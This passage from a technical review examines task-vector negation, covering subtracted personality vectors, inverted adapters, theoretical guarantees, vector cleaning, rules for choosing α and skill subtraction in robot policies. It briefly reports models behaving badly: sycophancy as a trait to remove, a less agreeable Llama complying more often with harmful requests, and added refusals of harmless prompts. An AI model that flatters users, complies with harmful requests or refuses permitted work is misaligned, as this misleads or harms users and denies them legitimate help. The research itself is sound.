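Subtracting the high vectors lowered all five scores, by between 0.89 and 1.96 points. Subtracting the low vectors should have raised them, and Sun and colleagues write that it did, but in their table all five scores are below the starting model's. They may have meant that the scores were higher than after *adding* the low vectors, but this is true of every trait except neuroticism.

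Take openness. Adding the low vector changes the score by −2.18, and subtracting it changes the score by −0.80. The odd part, which changes sign with α, is therefore (−2.18 + 0.80) / 2 = −0.69. The even part, which does not, is (−2.18 − 0.80) / 2 = −1.49. More than two thirds of the drop from adding the vector would have occurred with either sign. The same calculation for all ten vectors gives:

| Trait | High vector, odd part | High vector, even part | Low vector, odd part | Low vector, even part |
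|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.36 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.07 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −1.03 |
| Extraversion | 1.57 | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Agreeableness | 1.05 | −0.60 | −1.14 | −1.78 |
| Neuroticism | 1.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.60 |

The odd part is larger than the even part for every high vector and smaller for every low vector. For low neuroticism, the odd part has the wrong sign, because subtracting the vector made the model seem calmer than adding it did.

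Subtracting the high vectors appears to reverse the traits much more reliably, but that may be partly luck. If subtracting *any* of these vectors lowers scores, that general drop works against reversal for a low vector and looks like reversal for a high one. Comparing the two subtractions for each trait gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall is specific to the trait. The estimate assumes that the high and low vectors contain equal and opposite trait effects, and that subtracting either causes the same general drop. For openness, subtracting the high vector lowers the score by 1.96 and subtracting the low one lowers it by 0.80. The trait effect is half the difference, 0.58, or 30% of the fall after subtracting the high vector, and the other 1.38 is the general drop. The trait effect's share is 48% for extraversion and only 18% for neuroticism.

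The vectors keep some information about direction when subtracted. For all five traits, subtracting the high vector gives a lower score than subtracting the low one. The average gap is 0.89 points, about a third of the 2.78-point gap between adding the high vector and adding the low one.

An engineer who subtracted only the high vectors would probably attribute the whole drop to the trait. Subtracting a random vector as a control would not expose this mistake, because a random vector has none of the effects of conversational training that the ten vectors share. A stricter control is to subtract a vector trained toward the opposite trait on the same kind of data.

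### Why both signs lowered the scores

The questionnaire prompt instructed each model to imagine being a real person and not a language model, but after subtraction, some replies included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that subtraction had removed some general conversational ability along with the trait.

The disclaimers probably lowered the scores directly. The GPT judge had to score every reply from 1 (trait absent) to 5 and could not mark a reply as inapplicable. A model that denies having feelings doesn't sound outgoing, warm, or anxious, which would explain why neuroticism fell after both subtractions. The judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with human raters' scores on a sample of 400 replies, but the humans used the same scale, so they would have faced the same problem.

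Disclaimers could hide a successful reversal by lowering the average score. For example, if the model's ordinary replies averaged 4.6 for openness after the low-openness vector was subtracted, but 32% of all its replies were disclaimers with a score of 1, the overall average would be about 3.45, almost the same as the reported 3.44. Sun and colleagues don't report how often disclaimers occurred, so this is only a possibility. Counting them and scoring the remaining replies separately would test it.

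Subtracting a personality vector may bring out disclaimers because it also removes what the vectors have in common. Sun and colleagues think the overlap among their vectors (the cosine similarities above 0.3 mentioned earlier) reflects shared conversational structure and emotional expression. If c is this common part and t is the trait, the high vector is roughly c + t and the low vector is roughly c − t. Subtracting the low vector then adds t, as intended, but also removes c. At a similarity of 0.3, c makes up 65% of each vector's squared length if the two trait parts are exact opposites, and 30% if they are unrelated.

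A common part can explain the result only if the response is somewhat nonlinear, since a linear response has no even part. The nonlinearity could arise because the starting model already plays a person when the prompt asks it to. Adding c can't improve much on that, but removing enough of c may make the model drop the role. An effect that occurs in only one direction contributes equally to the odd and even parts.

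Experiments on another model provide some evidence for a common part of this kind. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft report on the 134 Qwen3.5-4B trait adapters described earlier, identified a direction shared by all the adapters from the second stage of training, which fine-tunes the model on its own in-character reflections and conversations. Adding this direction to the starting model raised the share of first-person, in-character replies from 0 to 46%. One reply changed from offering message templates to "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". Training a model on many different personalities can therefore teach it a general habit of speaking as a character. The draft doesn't report whether subtracting the direction brings out disclaimers.

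The bounded scale explains less. Openness and agreeableness both start at 4.24, so they can rise by at most 0.76 but fall by up to 3.24. This helps explain why these two traits rose least when Sun and colleagues added the high vectors and fell most when they subtracted them. It also accounts for some of the negative even parts. But a ceiling can only limit a rise, not cause a fall, and subtracting the low vector slightly lowered extraversion even though it had 2.20 points of room to rise.

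### Inverted adapters that act like their opposites

Subtraction worked much better in *Persona Cartography*. Baines and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B-IT, a chat model whose responses become frustrated, and eventually desperate, when it can't solve a problem. They gave it impossible problems over eight turns and had another model grade the frustration in its responses. An adapter that amplified neuroticism increased the frustration, and one that suppressed neuroticism reduced it. They then inverted both adapters by multiplying every weight change by −1. Each inverted adapter had an effect similar to the other adapter's original effect.

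The inverted suppressor provides the more important evidence because it raised frustration. The inverted amplifier lowered frustration, but that could have happened because the model lost some of its ability to converse in character, which couldn't explain an increase. By contrast, in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the edit corresponding to the inverted suppressor, subtracting the low-neuroticism vector, lowered neuroticism from 2.57 to 1.75.

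The training data may account for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning, which Sun and colleagues used, makes every reply in the dataset more likely, including whatever the high-trait and low-trait replies have in common. Direct preference optimization, which the Gemma adapters used first, instead increases the gap between the log-probability of a preferred reply and that of a rejected one. In the notation above, if the preferred reply pushes the weights along c + t and the rejected one along c − t, the update follows the difference:

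(c + t) − (c − t) = 2t

The common part cancels. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies gives −2t, so if a suppressor and an amplifier used the same pairs, their first training steps would be exact opposites. Later steps may not be opposites, because each is computed on weights that earlier steps have changed.

This cancellation works only if the two replies share everything except the trait. Baines and colleagues came closer to that by using one teacher model for both replies, which may be why their opposite adapters had negative cosine similarities while Sun and colleagues' opposite vectors had positive ones. Song and Zheng say an advantage of negation is that it needs no examples of the model behaving well. The subtraction itself may not need such examples, but they seem to help isolate the trait in the vector being subtracted.

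The Qwen adapters allow a more direct comparison, because their makers measured both training stages on the same traits. Adapters for opposite ends of a trait had an average similarity of −0.08 after preference training, compared with +0.12 for adapters from the stage that imitates the model's own transcripts. According to *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, imitation "makes everyone alike". Even −0.08 is much closer to 0, a right angle, than to −1, exact opposites. This is partly because the average covers many adjectives that aren't precise antonyms. A component shared by the adapters can also survive preference training. In *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, an earlier experiment in the same project, removing the average of all the adapters changed the similarity between opposite ends from −0.21 to −0.34. Engineers can clean a vector the same way before subtracting it.

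The project also tested subtraction on behavior. Its five main directions combine many adapters, with positive weights for some traits and negative weights for their opposites, so much of what the adapters share should cancel. The researchers moved Qwen3.5-4B both ways along each direction, by about one adapter's length according to the corrected figure on *Personality in weight space*. Another model then graded replies to 24 ordinary prompts from 1 to 7, without being told which edit had produced them.

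| Direction | Change when added | Change when subtracted | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.5 | −2.1 | 1.80 | −0.30 |
| Competence | +0.7 | −3.5 | 2.10 | −1.40 |
| Fearful withdrawal (graded as emotional stability) | +0.2 | −1.9 | 1.05 | −0.85 |
| Arousal | +1.5 | −0.6 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Imagination | +1.1 | −2.1 | 1.60 | −0.50 |

All five directions raised their trait when added and lowered it when subtracted, and the odd part was always larger than the even part. The two effects were still far from symmetric. Subtracting competence had five times the effect of adding it, which may partly reflect a high starting score of 5.7 on conscientiousness. These results are preliminary and come from one small model, but they are based on behavior rather than self-description. They fit the idea that subtraction works better when the training data is contrasting.

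The evidence for that idea remains indirect. Baines and colleagues used a different model, training method and measure from Sun and colleagues, and they compared inverted Gemma adapters on only one trait. Their method also ends with supervised fine-tuning, which could restore some of the common part. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged still affected Gemma's frustration. The common part has opposite signs in the inverted amplifier and the suppressor, so their similarity suggests that this side effect was small compared with the trait effect. The decisive experiment would be to train high and low vectors for the same traits in the same model, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with contrasting pairs, and subtract all of them.

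### When theory guarantees that negation works

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem mathematically. It studies a network and tasks simple enough to analyze exactly, without linearizing the network. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to label a sequence of tokens as +1 or −1. Some tokens carry the task's pattern, some carry the opposite pattern, and the rest are irrelevant. The label depends on which of the two patterns is more common.

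During training on such a task, the attention head learns to focus on tokens that carry the pattern, and some of the neurons in the next part of the network line up with the pattern or its opposite. The effect of subtracting one task on a second task therefore depends on how similar their patterns are. This similarity, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues call tasks aligned if ρ is positive, irrelevant if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

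They consider a model with two task vectors, θ₀ + τ₁ + ατ₂, and ask which values of α preserve the first task while making the model fail at the second.

| Relation between the tasks | Values of α with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant (ρ = 0) | Zero or any negative value |
| Contradictory (ρ < 0) | From slightly below zero down to a limit proportional to −1/ρ² |
| Aligned (ρ > 0, but not close to 1) | From zero up to a small positive value |

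The possible error on the first task also grows in proportion to the size of α, so a very large subtraction may do harm even when the tasks are irrelevant to each other. For aligned tasks, the guarantee doesn't cover any negative coefficient. The same neurons serve both tasks, and subtracting one task's vector weakens the other. The guarantees still hold when a rank-1 approximation replaces each weight change, which suggests that negation can work even when a fine-tune is stored as a small adapter.

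Li and colleagues checked the pattern in a small image model that classified red and green digits as odd or even. In the task to preserve, they colored 95% of odd digits red and 95% of even digits green. In the task to remove, they varied the link between color and parity. They then chose the α that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

| Relation | Measured similarity | Best α | Accuracy on task to preserve | Accuracy on task to remove |
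|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

With two possible answers, 50% means the model is guessing, so the first row shows removal. The 5% in the second row is a reversal, because the model gives the wrong answer almost every time. Subtraction may not be the only cause of this reversal. Only 5% of odd digits in the contradictory task were red, so a model that had learned from the preserved task to call red digits odd would score about 5% without any subtraction. For aligned tasks, not subtracting anything worked best.

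The theorem covers a much narrower case than removing a trait from a chat model. It assumes random starting weights, so a model trained only on the first task has learned nothing about the second that it could unlearn, and α = 0 therefore counts as successful unlearning for irrelevant tasks. The theorem also defines failure as high error, which doesn't distinguish random guessing from systematic errors. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) starts with a trained model, but it defines negation as subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model, which only restores the starting model. The paper proves that the starting model has a higher error on the fine-tuning task than the fine-tuned model.

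Li and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then tried to remove the first Harry Potter book by subtracting a vector for that book alone. They measured how closely the model's text matched each original. At α = −1, the match fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second, and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtracting a LoRA version of the vector lowered the match by 36%, 24% and 14%, so it affected the second book somewhat less.

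The measured similarity was 0.50 between the two Harry Potter books and 0.24 between the first book and *Pride and Prejudice*, so the damage followed the order that the theory predicts. A developer would have wanted to preserve the second Harry Potter book, but it lost almost as much as the first. Sycophancy may be similarly close to justified agreement, since in both cases the model tells users that they are right.

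## Isolating the trait and choosing how much to subtract

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 sycophantic replies so that she can subtract the resulting task vector. The replies praise weak essays and give in to mistaken users, but they also have a typical length, a cheerful tone and a narrow range of topics. Subtracting the vector pushes the model away from these features as well as from sycophancy. The same thing may have happened with Sun and colleagues' personality vectors.

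### Subtracting one opposite from the other

One remedy is to train two fine-tunes on the same prompts, one toward the trait and one away from it. Write S for what the two have in common and T for the trait:

v₊ = S + T

v₋ = S − T

As in preference training, the shared part cancels, and the difference v₊ − v₋ is 2T. The developer subtracts half the difference, because applying all of it at α = −1 would subtract 2T, twice the trait's trained strength. With LoRA, she has to multiply out BA for each adapter before taking the difference, and the result can have twice the rank of either adapter.

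Any two vectors fit these equations if S is half their sum and T is half their difference, so T may contain more than the trait. Suppose the sycophantic replies average 180 words and the candid ones 120. If T now stands for the trait alone and L for the effect of reply length, the vectors are S + T + L and S − T − L, and their difference is 2T + 2L. Subtracting that difference makes replies shorter as well as less sycophantic. Differences in author, vocabulary or topic cause the same problem. A simple check is to add half the difference to the starting model and see whether anything besides the trait changes.

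The choice of opposite dataset also matters. If its replies contradict every user, T contains agreement in general, and subtracting it will make the model argue with people who are right. If both datasets instead contain the same agreeing replies to users who are right, justified agreement becomes part of S and largely cancels, leaving mostly the effect of the replies to users who are wrong.

Some evidence suggests that differences between vectors carry usable information. Ilharco and colleagues trained a T5-base language model to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and it scored 90.8% on Amazon reviews. They then took a vector trained on unlabeled Amazon text, subtracted one trained on unlabeled Yelp text, and added the difference to the model. Accuracy rose to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% from training on labeled Amazon reviews. Presumably the subtraction cancelled the general skill of predicting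 review text and left what distinguishes the two sites. However, the gain was much smaller in the largest model, and the experiment only tested adding the difference to a model, not subtracting it.

Cancellation in the weights also requires both runs to store S in the same place. *Weight-space geometry*, a set of notes from the project that trained the 134 Qwen adapters, reports that training the same trait twice from different random LoRA initializations produced adapters with a cosine similarity of only 0.018. Such a low value is unsurprising because, early in training, an adapter can respond only to the few input directions in its random matrix A, and the directions in two random matrices barely overlap. For a single training step on the same data, the expected similarity is roughly the rank divided by the number of inputs, or 0.016 at rank 64 with 4,096 inputs.

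Two such adapters can still behave alike, so their shared parts may roughly cancel in the model's outputs. But the leftover weight changes remain in the vector and can damage the model. Starting both runs from the same A avoids most of this problem and takes no extra compute.

### Control adapters

When the opposite of a trait is hard to define or to write examples of, the developer can instead train a control adapter with the same pipeline, prompts, author and number of steps, but with neutral replies that don't show the trait. Its vector should be close to S, so v₊ minus the control vector should be close to T.

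Adding or subtracting a control adapter by itself also shows how much of an effect comes from the training procedure. In *Persona Cartography*, both the trait adapters and the control affected Gemma's frustration. Without the control, Baines and colleagues might have credited the whole effect to the trait adapters.

With preference pairs, you can easily build a control by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of the pairs. The text stays the same, but nothing consistently rewards the trait. This control can't reveal a difference in length between preferred and rejected replies, because the random swap cancels that too. The control training must otherwise match the real training. According to *Weight-space geometry*, the project first trained all 240 of its control adapters with the wrong objective. Retraining them left its table of control results unchanged to three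 decimal places, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

An opposite pair gives a less noisy estimate than a control if the two fine-tunes are true opposites. Suppose each run adds its own unrelated noise with squared length N. Half the difference between the opposites contains T plus noise with squared length N/2. The difference between a trait vector and a control also contains T, but its noise has squared length 2N, four times as much.

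### Removing what unrelated fine-tunes share

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, needed neither an opposite nor a matched control. They compared a toxic vector with fine-tunes that had nothing to do with toxicity and removed whatever overlapped. For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

1. Apply singular value decomposition to each fine-tune's weight change, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the output directions that the change can affect.
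2. Form the projection P = UUᵀ for each fine-tune. Multiplying by P keeps the part of a signal that lies in those directions and deletes the rest.
3. Multiply the projections together and find the eigenvectors of the product. A direction that both fine-tunes use survives intact and has an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that one of them lacks disappears and has an eigenvalue of 0.
4. Treat eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared. For two fine-tunes, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between their closest directions, so this allows a mismatch of up to about 23 degrees.
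5. Project the toxic vector onto the shared directions and subtract the result from it. What remains is the unique part.
6. Subtract only the unique part from the starting model.

One toxic vector came from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on ToxiGen, which contains machine-written hate speech and harmless text, and another from fine-tuning it on RealToxicityPrompts, which contains text from the internet. The comparison was repeated with other public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, including general chat models and ones trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. The control average in the table covers mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering.

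| Edit | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The "47% toxicity reduction" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 47 points on ToxiGen, from 79.1 to 32.1, or 59% of the original score. The two control averages correspond to the two toxic vectors. The edit lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 41.7 to 39.5 with one vector and 39.7 with the other. Subtracting the whole vector lowered it further, to 37.8. Model Surgery, an earlier method that uses a classifier on the model's internal activity to choose which weights to change, did about as well overall.

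Damirchi and colleagues also varied α, going to about −5, well past the usual limit of −1. That value is less extreme than it looks, because removing the shared part also shortens the vector. Toxicity fell as they subtracted more, and beyond some point the control scores fell too. The control scores fell more slowly when they had compared the toxic vector with more fine-tunes, and fastest when they had used only two chat models.

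The improvement over subtracting the whole vector may not all come from the decomposition. Damirchi and colleagues took baseline results from the Model Surgery paper, so the whole vector may come from a different training run with a different α. The effect of pool size is better evidence because only the decomposition changed in that comparison. Their image experiments also support the idea that shared parts carry general ability. They left out one dataset's vector at a time and combined the others to classify that dataset's images. Average accuracy was 61.5% with shared parts alone, 58.3% with complete vectors and 55.3% with unique parts alone.

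Two features of the method limit its use on other traits. First, a projection records which output directions a fine-tune uses, but not which way it pushes along them. A vector and its exact negative therefore have identical projections, so comparing a sycophancy vector with its negative would mark everything as shared and leave nothing to subtract. Second, comparing the vector with ordinary chat models is risky because, if those models are also sycophantic, the procedure may classify sycophancy as shared and leave it in the model.

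The procedure also requires low-rank weight changes. A full fine-tune usually changes a square matrix in every direction to some degree, so its projection is the identity, which again marks everything as shared. Anyone comparing full fine-tunes would first have to discard the smaller singular directions, which the published procedure does not do.

### Keeping the weight changes that agree

Repeated fine-tunes on the *same* data can also help, because some of the weight changes in each run come from its particular settings. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) trained 30 versions of CLIP on each image task, varying how strongly they distorted the training images. They kept a weight's change only if all 30 versions moved that weight in the same direction, then averaged the changes that remained. With three versions, changes of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 would average to about 0.027, while changes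 of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.04 would be set to zero.

Only 5–10% of the weights kept a nonzero change. Some of the zeros belong to attention layers that Kim and colleagues had frozen, so the filter was less selective than that percentage suggests. Thirty random signs would all agree only about once in 500 million cases, so the surviving changes are clearly not due to chance.

| Image encoder | Target accuracy, best single vector | Target accuracy, plain average | Target accuracy, agreeing signs only |
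|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 23.6% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.6% | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.3% |

Lower is better, and control accuracy was similar throughout. The improvement over the best single vector was only one to three points. Training in the tangent space helped much more, lowering ViT-B/32 to 8.9% with a single vector and 8.0% with the sign filter.

Adding the vectors shows more clearly how selective the filter is. In recognizing car models, the best single vector raised accuracy from 59.6% to 86.6% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. The filtered vector raised car accuracy to 87.1% and left ImageNet accuracy at 61.7%. Subtracting only the changes the filter discarded, those with conflicting signs, still lowered car accuracy to 40.2%, compared with 27.4% for the changes that agreed.

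For a trait, the filter removes the accidents of training but not the shared part S. If all 30 runs use the same sycophantic replies, the filter will keep the cheerful tone of those replies along with the sycophancy. To separate the two, the developer would have to vary the tone, length, format and topics between runs while keeping the trait constant. With LoRA, every run would also need the same initialization. Otherwise, at a similarity of 0.018, the signs in two adapters would agree only slightly more than half the time, and 30 adapters would have almost nothing in common.

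### Rules for choosing α

Even with a clean vector, the developer has to decide how much to subtract. In image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, subtracting more of a task vector at first lowered target accuracy faster than control accuracy, whereas subtracting random vectors lowered both together. So there is usually a range in which subtraction does more good than harm, and a rule for choosing α has to give a value within it.

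Ilharco and colleagues limited the rise in GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text to 0.5, which is 3% of GPT-2 Large's starting perplexity of 16.4. For a model that starts at 6, the same limit would allow a rise of 8%, so a percentage is a better limit than a fixed number.

The rule limits average damage on one kind of text. A 3% rise in perplexity could mean that every token became slightly less likely, or that one token in a hundred became 20 times less likely while the rest stayed the same. The rule doesn't ensure that arithmetic, instruction-following or conversation are preserved. The limit also has no effect if the search ends before reaching it. GPT-2 Small's perplexity rose only from 25.2 to 25.3, so its search probably stopped at the maximum coefficient tried, 1, with perplexity still well below the limit. That may be one reason its toxicity fell so little.

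The 95% rule from the image experiments sets a floor on control accuracy and selects the strongest edit that meets it. The chosen model therefore tends to score right at the floor, and it can easily fall just below it on new images.

Kim and colleagues applied the floor to a validation set and reported accuracy on separate test images. By their published figures, 11 of the 24 models they edited with the sign filter kept less than 95% of their starting accuracy, though the worst still kept 93.4%. Shortfalls could be larger with a control set much smaller than ImageNet. With 500 control prompts and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2 points, almost as large as the 3-point loss that the floor permits. A developer who needs to keep 95% of the starting accuracy on new inputs should therefore set the floor somewhat higher.

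**A calibrated limit on regressions.** In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) trained language models on correct answers that the models had found only after several attempts. They used a rule that explicitly allows for sampling error to limit the regression rate, the share of questions that the starting model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model gets wrong.

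They tested α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a calibration set held out of training. For each α, they computed an upper confidence bound on the regression rate, widened because they were testing four values. An α passed if its bound and those for all smaller values were at most 10%. They used the largest α that passed, or 0 if none did. The bound depends heavily on the amount of data. At 95% confidence, 20 regressions in 400 questions give an upper bound of about 8%, which passes, while 5 in 100, the same rate, give a bound of about 12%, which fails.

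The rule set α to 1 for 17 of 24 checkpoints, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. Average accuracy rose by 8.0 points over the starting models. Using α = 0.75 everywhere gave a gain only 0.4 points smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The rule reduced the number of checkpoints with a measured regression rate above 10% from four to one, which had a rate of 10.11% on the final test questions. Liu and colleagues say that the rule doesn't guarantee the limit in every case. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, about one failure in 24 is expected.

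This is still the strongest of the three rules, because its limit is meant to hold for new questions as well as the ones tested. But it applies only to new questions of the same kind, so a coefficient that passes on short factual disputes may fail in long conversations. It also limits only the overall rate of regressions, which can be low even if nearly all of them are on one topic.

Liu and colleagues were strengthening a fine-tune they wanted, with α between 0 and 1, but their rule could be adapted to subtraction. For sycophancy, a regression would be a case where the starting model agreed with a user who was right but the edited model contradicts that user. The developer would test α = −0.25, −0.5 and so on, and rule out every value from the first failure onward.

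All three rules select the largest edit whose damage is acceptable, which makes sense when the goal is to forget as much as possible. This would also need to change for sycophancy, because the largest acceptable edit may go too far and make the model argumentative. It would be safer to set a target sycophancy rate and use the smallest subtraction that meets it on fresh prompts. If no value of α both meets the target and stays within the limit on regressions, the vector needs more cleaning or the trait needs a different remedy.

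## What else changes, and whether the behavior comes back

The rules for choosing α limit damage only on the control task the developer measures. The developer may not notice damage elsewhere, or that a little more training could bring the removed behavior back.

### Side effects of personality adapters

A single personality adapter seems to do little harm to a model's general abilities. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues applied each of the ten trait adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately and found little or no effect on capability tests. Sun and colleagues scaled single vectors from α = 0.1 to 2.0 and found no notable difference on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following.

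Combining adapters does more damage. Baines and colleagues added five adapters to Llama at once, one per trait, with random coefficients. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell as the sum of the coefficients grew. Sums up to about 2 probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Above that, a loss became much more likely, though its size depended on which adapters they combined. Larger models seemed to lose much less accuracy.

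The limit of 2 resembles the one Sun and colleagues found for instruction-following, but the match may be a coincidence. Their tests of five vectors stopped at a coefficient of 0.5 each, so their evidence of damage above 2.0 comes from a single setting, where the coefficients sum to 2.5. Edits with the same coefficient sum can also differ in length. Five equally long vectors at α = 0.4 give an edit 0.9 times as long as one vector if the vectors are at right angles, and 1.3 times as long if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3.

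The drop in instruction-following may come from the part that all the personality vectors share, which builds up when they are added. This shared part is as strong in a single vector at α = 2 as in five vectors at α = 0.4, and stronger in five at α = 0.5. The length of the edit alone doesn't explain the drop. At a similarity of 0.3, five vectors at α = 0.5 make an edit about 1.7 times as long as one vector at α = 1, which is shorter than a single vector at α = 2, and that vector did no notable harm. If the shared part is the cause, a single vector should start to cause damage somewhere above α = 2, which Sun and colleagues didn't test. They report AlpacaEval scores only for added vectors, so the "As an AI" disclaimers remain their main evidence of what subtraction damages.

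Changing one trait can also affect safety. Baines and colleagues found that making Llama less agreeable, which a developer might do to reduce sycophancy, made it comply with harmful requests more often. Their definition of agreeableness includes altruism as well as trust and compliance, and lowering the trait apparently reduced the model's altruism more than its compliance.

Raising agreeableness had the opposite effect on WildJailbreak, a test with harmful and harmless prompts. The model complied with fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers, with adjusted coefficients, reduced harmful compliance with few extra refusals. A second adapter can therefore offset a side effect if the developer has measured that effect.

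Amplifying and suppressing a trait can have the same side effect. Baines and colleagues looked for traits that human psychology might miss. They had Llama hold 2,500 simulated conversations and answer a 72-item questionnaire after each one, and factor analysis of the answers gave four traits. They then trained an amplifier and a suppressor for one of these, initiative. The amplifier raised initiative and the suppressor had a weaker, less targeted effect, but both lowered another of the four traits, epistemic caution.

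### Subtracting skills from robot policies

The most detailed audit of subtraction is *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, in which Wang, Guo and colleagues edited vision-language-action policies, models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They tested each edit on every other skill as well as its target, which is rare in experiments on language models. Robot skills such as opening a drawer are very different from conversational traits such as sycophancy, so the numbers don't carry over.

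Their main policy has about 1.4 billion parameters and performs ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate expert from a shared starting model and subtracted the starting model's weights from the expert's to get a task vector. They then subtracted this vector from the policy that had all ten skills. This is removal by proxy, because the policy had learned its skills in a different training run.

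Wang and colleagues ran each edited policy 20 times on each task. They ran whole tasks because each movement changes what the robot sees next, so a small error in one prediction can grow. They counted a skill as suppressed if it succeeded in at most 20% of runs, and an edit as selective if the other nine skills still averaged at least 40% success. The table gives the results at full strength (α = −1). The third column shows how much of their normal success the other nine skills kept on average.

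| Subtracted skill | Success on that skill | Success kept by the others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0% | 44% | selective |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 0% | 64% | selective |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 5% | 51% | selective |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0% | 65% | selective |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 15% | 64% | selective |
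| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 44% | not suppressed |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 30% | 10% | not suppressed |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 37% | not suppressed |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0% | 0% | total collapse |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% | total collapse |

Even the edits that failed to suppress their target skill badly damaged other skills. Subtracting "put the bowl on the stove" left that skill perfect, but success on the other nine fell by more than half. The paper's scores contradict its claim that performance on control skills stayed high in the three cases without suppression.

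Wang and colleagues then chose, for each of the five selective edits, the weakest subtraction coefficient that brought the target to 0%. They retested the edited policies from 20 new starting positions.

| Subtracted skill | α | Success on that skill | Success kept by the others | Success on the worst-hit skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | −0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | −1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
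| Top drawer and bowl | −1 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Plate | −1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | −1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five targets stayed at 0%. The other skills kept only 52% of their normal success on average, and four of the five edits completely disabled at least one of them. With the cream cheese edit at α = −1, the target skill still succeeded in 15% of runs and the other skills kept 64% of their success. Moving to α = −1.25 reduced the target to 0%, but the other skills also lost nearly all their success.

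### A narrow useful range

In their finer dose–response measurements for the middle drawer, Wang and colleagues also tracked three other skills. The measurements show that the gap between too weak and too strong an edit can be small.

| α | Drawer success | Average success on three other skills |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| −0.6 | 10% | 77% |
| −0.7 | 0% | 75% |
| −0.8 | 0% | 75% |
| −1.0 | 0% | 38% |
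| −1.3 | 0% | 12% |
| −1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Going from −0.8 to −1 halves success on the other skills with no benefit. Some skills drop even more suddenly. Pushing the plate succeeded in every run at −0.75 and in none at −1. The three skills that still worked at −1 fell to 50%, 0% and 5% at −1.25. By −1.5 every target was at 0%, which the team attributes to general damage. Because the score records only success or failure, a gradual decline in the robot's movements could produce a sudden drop.

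The useful range also varies between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times, changing only the random order of the data. At α = −1, the three vectors reduced drawer success to 0%, 70% and 5%. A coefficient chosen for one vector may therefore fail for another trained on the same skill. The test is also noisy, since one edited policy scored 5% in one set of 20 runs and 20% in another from the same starting positions.

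The team found a more gradual decline in a different policy, π0.5. On one task, success fell from 85% to 70%, 30%, 15% and 0% as α went from 0 to −1 in steps of 0.25. The vector covered a whole group of tasks. If it was the policy's entire fine-tune, as the paper's definitions suggest, subtracting all of it at α = −1 would restore the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### How much depends on the sign

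Subtracting the drawer vector cut drawer success to 0%, while adding the same vector left it at 50%. Success on a second skill stayed high, at 100% after subtraction and 90% after addition. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the edit matters when its length is held equal.

Adding a skill's own vector shouldn't halve the skill, but here it does. If the unedited policy succeeds every time, subtracting the vector lowers success by 100 points and adding it lowers success by 50, so 75 points of the loss from subtraction don't depend on the sign of the edit. Success can't rise above 100%, which hides any benefit from addition but can't explain a 50-point drop. A random edit of the same size lowered drawer success to 75% and success on another skill from 95% to 40%, so some of the damage comes from changing the weights at all.

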